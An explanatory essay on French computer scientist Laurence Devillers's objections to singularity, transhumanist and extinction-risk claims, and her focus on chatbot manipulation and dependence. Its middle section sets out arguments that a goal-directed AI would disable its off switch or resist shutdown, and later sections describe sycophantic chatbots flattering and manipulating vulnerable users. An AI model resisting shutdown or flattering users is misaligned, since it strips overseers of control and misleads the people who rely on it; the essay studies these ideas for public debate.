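# Laurence Devillers on the singularity, transhumanism and existential risk from AI

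## Who Laurence Devillers is and which ideas she rejects

Laurence Devillers (born 1962) is a French computer scientist who studies emotion in conversations between people and machines. She is professor of artificial intelligence at Sorbonne University and does her research at the LISN, a computer science laboratory near Paris with ties to the CNRS, France's national research organisation. Since the late 2010s she has also spoken regularly in French public debate, usually arguing that talking machines that imitate affection need rules now, and that stories about machines outgrowing humanity distract people from that. The title of her November 2025 interview with DirectIndustry, *The Talk About Superintelligence Is Just Big Tech Marketing*, states her view. But she also warns of major risks from AI if nobody sets safeguards. That warning is the headline of Jourdin (2026), *Sans garde-fous,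 on va vers des risques majeurs*, which introduced an interview with her on 4 December 2026 for Public Sénat, the French Senate's television channel.

### From speech recognition to ethics

According to Sorbonne University's *Laurence Devillers*, she settled on her career through a phonetics course taught by Jean-Sylvain Liénard. He ran the LIMSI, a laboratory that later became part of the LISN, and supervised the doctorate on continuous speech recognition that she defended there in 1992. Her approach combined Markov models with neural networks. Markov models, the standard tool of the time, describe statistically how speech sounds unfold, and a computer fits one to the typical shape of each sound. Neural networks are programs made of simple connected units whose connection strengths change during training. Devillers used them to detect the differences between sounds, which requires less learning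 than modelling the full shape of every sound. Running several networks side by side, each from a different random starting point, improved the results further. She later recalled that her systems of that period took a month to turn an audio signal into phonemes, the basic sounds of a language.

Today's chatbots also run on neural networks, so she has known the technology for more than thirty years, and one of her convictions seems to date from her thesis. She told Sorbonne University that the recognisers came close to human performance, and yet "they are meaningless for the machine." Much of what she has said since about large language models (LLMs, the text-predicting models behind chatbots) restates that idea.

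After her doctorate, she worked on a French language-learning system at the Paris branch of the Stanford Research Institute. She became an associate professor at Paris-Saclay in 1995 and built dialogue systems, some for the SNCF, the national railway. In 2000 she began modelling emotion in the voice. Her 2006 habilitation, the French qualification for supervising doctoral research, dealt with how machines perceive, detect and generate emotions, according to ActuIA, a French AI news site. CNRS Le Journal's *Laurence Devillers* also lists French and European projects on social interaction between people and robots, including Romeo and Joker. She holds a Sorbonne chair in computer science applied to the social sciences and heads the HUMAAINE chair at the LISN, which studies affective interaction between humans and machines and its ethics.

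Devillers began treating ethics as a subject of its own in 2016. From 2017 she sat on the ethics committee of Allistène, an alliance of French digital research bodies, and then on the national pilot committee for digital ethics. The national committee took on questions from the prime minister, including one on chatbots. She also chairs the Blaise Pascal Foundation, which promotes public understanding of mathematics and computing. It has made short school modules on topics such as harassment and the capture of attention, and she complained to DirectIndustry that the education ministry was slow to adopt them.

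Polytechnique Insights' *Laurence Devillers* lists four books by Devillers for the general public: *Des robots et des hommes* (2017), *Les robots émotionnels* (2020), *IA, ange ou démon ?* (2025) and *Living with AI* (2026), whose title it gives in English. She and the comics artist Enki Bilal also published *Intelligence artificielle* (Bilal and Devillers, 2018), an illustrated inquiry into the technologies "that change our lives". She co-wrote a play, *Who Hacked Garoutzia?*, which opened in Avignon in 2023.

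Her research has stayed close to the voice. Her page in the computer science publication index dblp, *Laurence Devillers*, lists her as a co-author of a 2024 study of linguistic nudges, or small pushes in wording, by robots, smart speakers and humans. Her opinions on whether a talking machine can steer a person draw on her own experiments, while her opinions on how far AI in general will go are those of a well-informed colleague of the people who work on it.

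### How a machine sorts voices into emotions

The method is ordinary supervised learning. Researchers collect recordings of people speaking, and human listeners label each one with an emotion, such as anger or sadness. Software then converts each recording into numbers that describe how the person spoke, regardless of the words. Devillers names the voice's timbre, rhythm and energy, and many systems also track pitch. A neural network uses these numbers to produce a label. During training, the program adjusts the network's internal settings until its labels match the human ones as often as possible. The network can then label recordings that were not in the training set.

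An emotion-recognition system outputs a category, such as "sadness", that has no meaning for the machine. The computer-vision researcher Jean Ponce made this point about image recognition in a debate with Devillers at the Sorbonne in March 2018, which the French free-software association April transcribed as *À quand un Nobel pour une Intelligence artificielle ?* (2018). He said that for a program that recognises dogs, a dog is category number one. Devillers was careful to say that emotion-recognition systems detect expressiveness in behaviour, which may or may not be what the person feels.

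She also told the audience that deep learning on the voice identified four emotions correctly about 70% of the time, and that she did not know whether this counted as detecting emotions well. If the four were equally common, guessing would be right 25% of the time, so the system was clearly picking up something in the signal. It succeeded with extreme expressions, such as someone shouting that they were fed up, but could not interpret an ironic remark. Ponce also cautioned that evening that a trained system can only be relied on where new data resemble its training data. Accuracy measured on one set of speakers may therefore not hold for, say, frail people talking in a noisy care home.

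The 70% figure dates from 2018 and isn't a guide to the current state of the art. Her group has since combined several kinds of signal, and in a 2024 paper it predicts emotions both as named categories and as positions on continuous scales. She also said in 2018 that emotional speech is much easier to produce than to recognise, and that point has probably dated less than the figure. A machine that is poor at telling whether someone is sad can already say "I am sad for you" in a convincing voice, which she described as bluff because the machine feels nothing.

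This has a lot to do with why she went public, for which she gave two reasons that evening. The first was that claims in the press about her field staggered her, because the science was nowhere near them. Her example was Sophia, a talking robot made by Hanson Robotics. The company had presented it at the United Nations as able to converse with politicians, and Saudi Arabia had granted it citizenship. Devillers said that a human operator ran it remotely and called it a puppet. She called talk of humans becoming robots, or being ruled by them, "Frankenstein". The second reason was her own work on robotic assistants for elderly people, in which she saw how strongly such machines could manipulate them.

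Devillers thought the public was overrating these machines and underrating what they could do to a lonely person. These complaints are compatible, since a machine can be persuasive without understanding anything. But evidence for one is not evidence for the other, because the first is about what AI can't do and the second is about what it already does.

### Singularity, superintelligence, transhumanism, existential risk

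The public tends to hear the visions she objects to as a single story, in which machines become conscious, surpass us, and then either kill us or make us immortal. This story combines at least four ideas.

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the core idea of the singularity in 1965. He argued that a machine that beat every human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better one, which could design a better one still. He called the result an intelligence explosion. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularised the word "singularity" in a 1993 essay and expected the means of creating superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), dated it to 2045 and relied on a different argument, the long exponential growth of computing power. All three versions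 describe a hypothetical point at which machines improve so fast that people can no longer follow or control the change.

Speed is central to the idea of the singularity, but people tend to leave it out when they retell the idea. *Les promesses de la singularité technologique*, a critical study by Leroux and Larivée from the Université de Montréal, dated February 2026, includes it, describing a sudden leap that carries AI past human intelligence. Ponce, asked in 2018 to define the term for the audience, said, half joking, that it was the day the machine becomes intelligent like you and me and perhaps comes to destroy us all. His definition includes a level of ability and a threat, but no acceleration.

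Superintelligence means an AI that outperforms the best humans at almost every intellectual task, however quickly it reaches that level. *La super-intelligence est-elle déjà parmi nous ?*, an episode of the French technology podcast Zoom Tech, correctly distinguishes it from the singularity and from artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. Two days later Elon Musk posted about entering the singularity, and Zoom Tech conflates the terms by presenting this as his claim that superintelligence already exists. A proof in number theory, however great, is not direct evidence of either the runaway self-improvement that defines the singularity or superiority in almost every field.

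Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome human biological limits, including ageing and death. *Transhumanisme*, a hostile opinion piece in CNRS Le Journal, describes the final aim as the fusion of human and computer. Its best argument is that loading a person's mind into a machine would require knowing how the brain works and what makes one brain differ from the next. Biology has little to offer on the second point, so on this view the obstacle lies more in biology than in AI.

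An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term into use in 2002. AI is one of several possible sources of such a risk, and Numerama's *L'IA pourrait-elle vraiment provoquer la disparition de l'humanité ?* (2026) describes five scenarios. In the most famous, an overpowering AI pursues its goal with no regard for human survival. AI might also help somebody make a biological weapon, contribute to the outbreak of a nuclear war, or wear societies down through unemployment, disinformation and division. The article suggests that this last danger may be the most credible.

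Rejecting one of these four ideas gives little reason to reject the others. Superintelligence could arrive without a singularity if each generation of machines took its builders years of ordinary engineering. A singularity might also go well. Kurzweil looks forward to it, and Ponce, who thought it very remote if it came at all, saw no particular reason for a machine to be nasty rather than kind. Neural implants and gene therapy do not depend on a thinking machine. Transhumanism also includes a view of what should happen, so a person can believe every forecast and still find the project repellent, or share the hope and think the forecasts silly. Even if a sceptic is entirely right about the singularity, that does not rule out extinction through a biological weapon.

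Proving that superintelligence is impossible would also rule out Good's intelligence explosion, which ends in superintelligence, and the scenario of the overpowering machine. Devillers made a weaker claim at the Sorbonne in 2018. She said that most researchers regard the singularity as not at all certain and that nobody knows what will happen later on. An uncertain danger can still be worth preparing for, so much of her disagreement with people who worry about extinction concerns how to respond to dangers nobody can rule out.

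### The French quarrel

By the time Devillers entered the debate, people in France had already taken sides. In his book *Le mythe de la Singularité* (2017), Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist at the Sorbonne, argues that the singularity is a myth presented as science, and that faster processors do not give a machine a will of its own. Leroux and Larivée, who cite him, go further and compare the believers' use of scientific language with pseudoscience. They also question the motives of the movement's "messiahs". CNRS Le Journal raises similar doubts about transhumanists, describing an "economy of promises" in which investors pay now for cures and immortality later. Such suspicion is often reasonable, but someone with a financial interest in a forecast can still be right about the technology.

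The most vocal figure on the other side is Laurent Alexandre, a physician and essayist who has announced "the death of death" and now writes about AI and French politics. He expects AI to overtake the intelligence of nearly all humans in 2027, and says that France's next president will be in office when superintelligence arrives. Devillers is clearly closer to Ganascia on all of this. But Alexandre also thinks it would be extremely dangerous to hand government over to AI, and he wants limits that would stop AI from improving itself without human control.

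## Her case against the singularity, transhumanism and Musk's warnings, 2017 to 2022

Devillers made most of her arguments against the singularity in one evening, at the Sorbonne round table of March 2018. The other guests were Jean Ponce and Benjamin Bayart, a computer engineer and digital-rights campaigner. The moderator, Nicolas Martin, opened with Stephen Hawking's warning that a full artificial intelligence would take off on its own and redesign itself ever faster, and that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. Martin grouped Elon Musk with Hawking. According to April's transcript, all three guests told the audience not to worry about this, but they gave different reasons and sometimes objected to each other's.

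### How sure she was

Devillers said most researchers considered the singularity far from certain, though she did not call it impossible. Ponce went a little further, saying that people were already talking about the singularity in the 1980s and that he saw no scientific evidence that it was any closer than twenty years before. Bayart compared Hawking's scenario to God coming back down to earth: we would be outclassed then too, but nothing suggests that it is about to happen. Devillers had made a similar argument the year before in her book *Des robots et des hommes*. In the review *Laurence Devillers, Des robots et des hommes, mythes, fantasmes et réalité*, Dolbeau-Bandin (2018) quotes her as writing that robots equal or superior to humans "are not for tomorrow".

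Survey evidence supports Devillers's description of most researchers. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in 2016 and published the results as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018). The combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outdo humans at every task within 45 years. The median respondent gave only a 10% chance that machines would become vastly better than humans within two years of that point, which is roughly what a singularity requires. But the median respondent also gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, which is a high probability for such a severe harm.

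By 2020 she was making a stronger claim. In a debate with the psychiatrist Serge Tisseron, transcribed in April's *Le robot, mon ami ?*, she said that a machine would in no way become creative or acquire functions that no engineer had planned. (The transcript's heading gives July 2018, but the speakers are just coming out of the Covid lockdown.) This is hard to reconcile with an example she had used herself at the Sorbonne. Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, started out on Twitter declaring its love of humans and was praising Nazis by the end of the day. By her account, the engineers had rewarded the program for repeating whatever engaged people, and it discovered "all by itself" that inflammatory politics did so. Ponce added that malicious users who knew the system's weaknesses had attacked it, but on that account too, Tay did something its engineers hadn't planned.

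### Computing power

Forecasts like Ray Kurzweil's rely on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Martin asked whether another fifty years of this doubling might give a machine access to what words mean. Devillers answered that Moore's law had nothing to do with it. More computing power lets a machine process more data, but it doesn't give the machine reason, emotion, consciousness or the ability to reflect on what it has just learned.

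Ponce partly agreed. He said computing power and data are indispensable but not enough without research into better models of the problem. He also partly retracted his own remark that a dog is only "category number one" to a program. People were already working on the relation between text and images, so he expected something like meaning to emerge gradually. Bayart thought much more was needed. He said a computer could eventually run a mathematical model of intelligence if somebody gave him one, but nobody can say what intelligence is even in ordinary words. Engineers had put chess and then go into equations, he said, but those equations described only the games.

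The argument works against Kurzweil, since a curve showing faster chips doesn't show what software will be able to do, but it was a poor guide to the next few years. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, measured how well language models predict the next piece of text as the models get bigger and train on more data with more computing power. The error score fell smoothly, by roughly a tenth for every tenfold increase in computing power, provided it was used efficiently. Later that year OpenAI's GPT-3, trained only to predict text, could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic, although nobody had first written down a formula for intelligence. Ponce's version of the argument has held up best, because these gains took computing power, data and a new network design, the transformer of 2017.

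Devillers can still say that none of this makes a machine conscious, but I. J. Good's intelligence explosion requires a machine that is good at designing machines, whether or not it is conscious.

### A body and an appetite for life

Her main argument starts from the body. She told the audience that we are what we are because we have one, and that wanting things is part of being alive. Spinoza called this striving to persist *conatus*. Nobody knows how to put it into a machine, so a machine has no determination of its own.

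She relied on the neurologist Antonio Damasio for the science. His best-known patient, whom he called Elliot, kept a normal intelligence after surgeons removed a brain tumour along with damaged frontal-lobe tissue, but he hardly felt anything any more and could no longer run his life or make sensible decisions. Damasio concluded that human reasoning depends on feeling, and that feeling depends on signals from the body. Devillers applied this to her own field in a magazine article, *L'IA affective, de nouvelles avenues pour la santé* (Devillers, 2020). Psychologists usually distinguish the felt side of an emotion, the body's reaction and the outward expression. She wrote that engineers model only the expression, and that in the machine there is "neither feeling, nor desire, nor pleasure, nor intention".

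Ponce objected that giving a machine a body is feasible, since a robot is already a physical thing with sensors that perceives and handles objects. Devillers replied that such robots are empty, and asked what would make one want to do anything, even if it had every sensor in the world. So she means a living body, with needs. But she allowed for an exception in April's 2020 debate, where she said she knew researchers who were trying to build homeostasis into a robot. Homeostasis is the self-regulation by which a living body keeps its temperature, energy and so on within safe limits. The researchers model a kind of pain and pleasure so that the robot will have intentions. If researchers are already working on this, robots may not always lack conatus.

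Spinoza's idea of conatus also fits Devillers's argument poorly. In the third part of the *Ethics*, he wrote that *each thing*, as far as it can, strives to persevere in its being. He did not restrict this striving, or conatus, to living things, so on a literal reading stones and laptops have it too. His narrower idea of desire, which is appetite together with consciousness of it, would suit her argument better.

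She said that evening that machines with nothing human about them can perform human tasks, just as a plane flies without flapping its wings. That is the best counterexample to her own argument. Elliot's case shows how people decide, but not whether a machine could decide well in some other way. A chess program, for example, picks excellent moves without having a body.

### Can a machine without desires resist being stopped?

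The argument matters most as reassurance that a machine without desires won't seek power or mind being switched off. The scientists Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun made the same case in *Scientific American* in 2019, arguing that evolution gave animals a survival instinct and that intelligence can exist without it.

Steve Omohundro had already answered this in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). A robot whose only goal is to play good chess will play no more chess if somebody unplugs it. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to prevent it, even though nobody gave it a fear of death. Omohundro thought that sufficiently advanced systems would tend to resist being unplugged and to gather resources unless their designers explicitly counteracted these tendencies.

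The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that almost any goal implies self-preservation. His example is a robot that fetches coffee, which it can't do if it is switched off. Suppose the robot scores 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it doesn't, and there is a 10% chance that someone switches it off on the way. Its expected score is 0.9 if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it disables the switch first, so a system that simply picks the action with the highest expected score will disable the switch. Isaac Asimov, whose robot stories came up at the Sorbonne, gave his robots a separate law telling them to protect themselves, but on Russell's account nobody needs to write one.

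This reply holds only if the robot can plan, its model of the world includes its own off switch, and nothing in its goal counts against tampering. LeCun, arguing with Russell online in 2019, said that designers would have to be very foolish to leave such safeguards out. Russell's remedy is to make the machine unsure what people want. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, explained why this helps. If a robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10, going ahead is worth 2 on average and switching itself off is worth 0. Letting the owner decide is worth 6 on average, because the owner stops the bad plan and allows the good one. So the robot does best by leaving the switch in working order. The advantage disappears if the robot is already certain that its plan is good,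 and it shrinks if the owner judges badly.

Devillers was right about the machines of 2018, though I'd give a different reason from hers. AlphaGo, the program that had beaten the world's best go players, could not resist shutdown because it dealt only with positions and moves on a go board. Its lack of an appetite for life made no difference. That protection weakens as engineers build systems that plan and act in the wider world, whether or not those systems ever feel anything. Tay, with its reward for engagement, had already shown on a small scale that a program pursuing a target can behave in ways its makers never wanted.

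### Frankenstein and Sophia

Devillers also attributed the fear to the stories Europeans grow up with, in which somebody makes a human-like creature to help with the work and the creature inevitably rebels. The Japanese have a different tradition, in which the artificial being defends people. Her book traces the Western story back to the Golem and to Galatea, the statue that comes to life in Greek myth. According to Dolbeau-Bandin, the book presents the transhumanists as adopting this dark side of robotics from science fiction, with promises of eternal youth, lives of more than 500 years and even immortality.

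Asimov had the same complaint and called it the Frankenstein complex. The complaint is fair when applied to newspapers that illustrate every article on AI with the Terminator. But people told stories about plagues long before anyone understood infection, and the stories didn't make plagues any less real. Friendly robots in Japanese comics are no better as evidence than the Terminator. Omohundro's chess robot does exactly what its makers asked, unlike Frankenstein's creature, which rebels against its maker.

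Her suspicion of public displays is better supported. At the Sorbonne she had called the robot Sophia a puppet with a remote operator. In January 2020, in DirectIndustry e-magazine's *Interview. Should We Fear Smart Robots?*, she said that Sophia followed a script written by engineers. On either account, the robot wasn't choosing its own words. She said that as soon as we hear a machine speak, we assume that it understands. People make similar assumptions about much simpler machines. After her book came out, a reader wrote to ask her what a robot vacuum cleaner was thinking when it kept stopping in the middle of the room.

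Ben Goertzel, a believer in the singularity who was then chief scientist at Sophia's maker, Hanson Robotics, more or less conceded the point in 2017. He told *The Verge* that a beautiful smiling robot face gives people the feeling that human-level AI may be near, while a talk on his actual methods does not. Still, exposing Sophia as a puppet doesn't show how far AI as a whole had come. By January 2020 OpenAI had released GPT-2, a language model that wrote whole paragraphs without a script and was a better guide to AI's progress than Sophia.

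### Musk, Hawking and motive

At the Sorbonne, Devillers distinguished Hawking's warnings from Musk's. She described Hawking as a pure researcher, used to the scales of astrophysics, who was surely thinking about machines "light-years" away. Musk, she said, was running a race for economic power, and these fears would help him raise money. She admired his cars and rockets, and told the audience to be very careful about who says what. Bayart agreed with her about Musk and pointed to the tens of billions at stake. Ponce said he wouldn't try to guess either man's motives.

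Her reading of Hawking doesn't hold up well. The warning that Martin read out contained no date, and in 2014 Hawking had also written an article on this point with Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They imagined a superior alien civilisation sending word that it would arrive in a few decades, and asked whether we would tell it to call when it got here. They thought people were treating AI more or less this way, and they wanted serious research to start immediately.

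Her suspicion has some basis in Musk's case. He founded the brain-implant company Neuralink in 2016, and he has argued that linking brains to computers is the only way to avoid domination by machines, as Futuribles' *L'Homme augmenté* (2024) reports. He therefore stands to gain when people fear AI. But he called AI our biggest existential threat in 2014, before Neuralink existed, and in 2017 he urged American state governors to regulate AI before it did harm. It is hard to see what his car company, which depends on AI for automated driving, stood to gain from such regulation.

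Even if Devillers was right that Musk had a financial motive, that motive could cancel the weight of his warning but would not be evidence that the danger isn't real. If you put the chance that the danger is real at 20%, and think Musk is three times as likely to warn of it when it is real as when it isn't, his warning should raise your estimate to about 43%. If you think he would give the warning in either case because it pays, your estimate should stay at 20%.

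A speaker's motives matter only when we are taking their word for something. Anyone can check Omohundro's argument about the chess robot, and it would be equally good or bad if Musk had thought of it. The test of motive also has to apply to everyone, including Devillers, whose own field gains if the public worries about manipulation. I doubt anyone would dismiss her findings for that reason. She has kept using the argument from motive, and in her 2025 interview with DirectIndustry she applied it to the big technology companies in general.

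### Implants, living machines and copies of the dead

Her objections to transhumanism are more scattered. On Neuralink, she said only that Musk wanted to put implants in our children's heads and that talk of a singularity served this project. She did not discuss whether the implants would work. Musk announced the company's first human implant in January 2024, according to Futuribles' *Elon Musk, an unscrupulous visionary?* (2024). But helping a paralysed patient control a computer is far from helping humanity keep pace with a superintelligence. Someone could share Musk's fear and still think his remedy useless.

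The idea of building machines out of living matter alarmed her more. She saw the "real danger" at present in the manipulation of biology and the mixing of the living with the non-living. Ponce interrupted to say that this was a question for biologists and that nobody at the table was qualified. He had a point, since she named no particular experiment or harm. Her other arguments suggest why it bothered her. She had said that a machine would need living material to have real emotion, so one made partly of living cells might gain the appetite for life whose absence she found reassuring.

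The idea had some basis in research. In October 2022, Brett Kagan and colleagues at the company Cortical Labs, with university partners, reported growing human and mouse neurons on a chip and getting them to improve at the video game Pong. Other neuroscientists objected to the word "sentience" in the paper's title.

A few minutes after the exchange with Ponce, Devillers used the phrase "the real danger" again, this time for the blurring of the line between people and artefacts. Her example was Japanese work on digital clones that copy a person's voice and personality. In 2020 she told DirectIndustry e-magazine that it was "unconscionable" to try to reproduce a human, because the copy makes it so easy to deceive people. Someone can make a cloned voice say things its owner never said, even after the owner has died.

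Start-ups now sell this as a product called a deadbot, a chatbot trained on a dead person's messages and recordings. One company, Deepbrain AI, charges $10,000 for an avatar with the face and voice of the deceased. Devillers gave her fullest account of deadbots in *Will we live on in the form of virtual avatars?*, published in Polytechnique Insights. The person does not survive in the program, which learns patterns from what they left behind and fills the gaps from a much larger model, so it will produce words they might never have spoken. She traced the demand to a very old wish to be immortal, and noted that one avatar per dead person makes good business. Her verdict was milder than in 2020, as she called the technology "not necessarily positive or negative" but said that society wasn't ready. She and the philosopher Laurent Bibard also discussed its ethics in a video for The Conversation,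 *Et si… la technologie nous rendait immortels ?* (Bibard, 2022).

Transhumanists hope for more than this. Didier Coeurnelle, co-president of the Healthy Life Extension Society, listed three routes to digital immortality in MedicalExpo e-magazine's *"Deadbots" and Holograms*: merging with a machine, moving one's consciousness onto a computer, or leaving behind a virtual copy. Devillers has discussed the copies at length and merging briefly, but she seems to have said very little about moving a mind to a computer. When Martin asked the Sorbonne panel to imagine a complete simulation of a human brain, she said she was appalled to have landed in science fiction at a scientific event. Bayart answered that a simulated brain may not be a brain, just as there is no water when it rains in a video game, and that it would go mad within minutes without a simulated body to feed it sensations. The usual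 reply is that a simulated calculation is a real calculation, unlike simulated rain, and that thinking may be more like calculating than like rain. Devillers's views on the body and feeling suggest that she would side with Bayart.

Devillers also worries that a grieving son or daughter may be unable to switch off a deadbot, a problem that Omohundro and Russell did not consider. "You can't turn them off," she told Polytechnique Insights, "because they represent someone you love."

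## The pause letter, the extinction statement and the harms she puts first, from 2023

In 2023 two short public texts made the dangers of AI front-page news. For years Devillers had traced such warnings to science fiction and to businessmen like Musk, but many of the people now issuing them were leading AI researchers.

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published the pause letter in late March, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. Daily Maverick's *Pause giant AI experiments, Musk and other experts urge* (2023) reprints it. The signatories asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. They wanted the laboratories to use the pause to write shared safety rules with outside experts.

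The headline of Perrigo (2023), *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*, named Musk, but Stuart Russell also signed, as did Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. In *Call for a Pause in Artificial Intelligence Developments* (2023), Alliance VITA, a French bioethics campaign group, counted 1,000 signatures at the launch and 20,000 by 11 April, and complained that nobody had checked who the signatories were. It added that Musk's foundation had supplied about €3.5 million of the institute's roughly €4 million in funding in 2021.

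Devillers answered the letter in December 2023 in *La société face aux avancées des sciences et des techniques*, an article she wrote with a geneticist for the journal *Futuribles* (Courtier-Orgogozo and Devillers, 2023). They wrote that a moratorium seemed "unachievable" in the present situation because AI's potential benefits are too great and our societies too competitive, both internally and with each other. By then the six months had run out and no leading laboratory had paused, which supported their view.

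This objection concerns whether a pause could happen and leaves open whether one would be good. The two authors share the letter's main worry. They put the mismatch between the speed of innovation, the time society needs to think and economic interests "at the centre of the ethical problem". Competition also explains why the signatories turned to governments. If every laboratory gains by carrying on regardless of what the others do, none will stop alone, but all of them might accept a rule that binds everyone. The article ends by asking for worldwide cooperation on AI, which competition would also make difficult.

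Alliance VITA dismissed the letter's questions about losing control as "pure science-fiction", a harsher verdict than Devillers's. It cites her only for telling the radio station France Inter that ChatGPT doesn't reference its sources.

### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that more than 350 people had signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern neural networks, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI's Sam Altman had not signed the pause letter, which would have required his company to stop some of its work, whereas the extinction statement required no particular action from anyone.

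There is little on record from Devillers about the extinction statement. Her Futuribles article discusses the call for a pause but not the statement, although the article appeared seven months after it. Her views on the singularity don't show what she thinks of the statement either, since it does not mention machines improving themselves. It is unclear whether she signed either text.

### Attention to present harms

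Courtier-Orgogozo and Devillers wrote that people take AI for an intelligent being that possesses the truth, and that this idea "camouflages the real issues", which they listed as growing disinformation, growing inequality and the exhaustion of the planet. That year, many critics of the extinction statement similarly argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing.

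Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, replied on the day of the statement that societies can manage several risks at once. He wrote that it would be reckless to attend only to present harms, and also reckless to ignore them. People do manage several risks when they buy fire insurance and also lock their doors. But a parliament has a limited number of sitting days, and his reply assumes that there is enough attention for every risk.

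Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three experiments with about 10,800 people, they showed some participants news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat. Those participants became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias, disinformation or lost jobs, and present harms remained the greater concern. The results are good evidence against the distraction claim for public opinion, but less so for legislators and funders, whose time and money are limited.

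There is some evidence on legislation, though. The European Union's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models, published in July 2025, lists four risks for companies to assess: help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over the model, and harmful manipulation. The code therefore covers both manipulation, which is Devillers's own subject, and loss of control, the scenario she finds far-fetched.

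### From ELIZA to ChatGPT

Her account of manipulation starts with ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT described in 1966. It searched a typed sentence for a keyword, matched the sentence to a pattern, swapped the pronouns and put the pieces into a ready-made reply. "My boyfriend made me come here" came back as "Your boyfriend made you come here". If ELIZA found no keyword, it produced something like "Please go on". The best-known version imitated a therapist using Carl Rogers's method of reflecting a client's words back. Weizenbaum chose this role because such a therapist can get away with knowing almost nothing about the world.

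His secretary had watched him build the program for months, and after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. He concluded that a short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

Devillers told DirectIndustry in November 2025 that today's chatbots also pick up your key words and feed them back, so you feel understood "when it's just the machine echoing your words". This encourages people's tendency to project thoughts and feelings onto machines that behave in human-like ways, and they can become attached.

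The comparison is right about the effect but misses a difference in cause. Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA's echoes by hand, while a modern chatbot acquires its agreeable manner in training. As Courtier-Orgogozo and Devillers explain, engineers first train a model to predict the next piece of text, then refine it on chosen examples, and finally adjust it towards the answers human raters prefer. Raters like agreement, and Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that confirmed their mistake over a correct one. A company can therefore build a flattering chatbot without intending to.

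Developers can also train some of the flattery out of a model. Devillers called the newest models, particularly ChatGPT-5, the worst manipulators. She seems to have been wrong about which model flattered most, since OpenAI's own tests found that flattering replies fell from 14.5% to under 6% with GPT-5 on questions designed to provoke them. But she seems to have been right about how flattery affects people. When OpenAI withdrew the older and warmer GPT-4o in August 2025, users protested so strongly that the company brought it back for paying customers within days.

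The danger is greatest for someone who is already losing touch with reality. Cadot (2026), in *Complaisance, mimétisme*, reports that three psychiatrists describe an "amplification spiral", in which the chatbot agrees with the user, imitates their way of talking and adapts to them personally. A shaky idea then becomes a certainty, because the chatbot is the only conversation partner that is always available and it never questions the idea.

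### Dependence

People do turn to chatbots for comfort, but estimates of how many vary widely. Guignier (2026) reports in *Mon ami artificiel* that therapy and companionship made up 11% of the uses a Harvard Business Review study recorded in June 2026, up from 5% a year earlier. Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI, sorted a large sample of actual ChatGPT messages for *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) and found that only 1.9% concerned relationships and personal reflection. The first figure is a share of recorded uses and the second a share of messages, so they don't contradict each other, and neither measures dependence.

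In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. Golberg (2026) reports in *Accros à ChatGPT ou Claude, ils rejoignent des groupes de parole* that some people who can't stop using chatbots now meet on Zoom in groups modelled on Alcoholics Anonymous.

It is harder to establish whether the chatbot causes the trouble. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot use for four weeks. Some participants typed, while others talked to a neutral or an expressive voice. Heavy users ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable whichever version they had. But the participants chose how long to spend with the chatbot, so loneliness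 may have led them to use it more. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025) that a conversation with an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as one with a person. People who feel less lonely at first could still become dependent a year later, and a four-week study is too short to show whether they do.

Devillers said in the interview that children had killed themselves while using these systems. American parents have sued the chatbot company Character.AI over the death of a 14-year-old in 2024, and OpenAI over that of a 16-year-old in 2025. Alliance VITA describes an earlier death, that of a Belgian father who had spent weeks discussing climate change with a chatbot named Eliza, which never challenged his despair. These cases show that a chatbot can fail someone in a crisis, and perhaps make the crisis worse, but not how often this happens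 or how many people chatbots have talked out of suicide.

### Nudges, propaganda and persuasion

Devillers's own group has run experiments on linguistic nudges. For *Nudges with Conversational Agents and Social Robots* (2020), Hugues Ali Mehenni, Devillers and colleagues took a robot and a smart speaker into a primary school. Children aged five to ten decided how much of something to keep and how much to share, and then an adult or one of the machines tried to change their decision. The first results suggested that the machines influenced the children more than the adult did. The experiment was small, and the researchers presented it as a first attempt.

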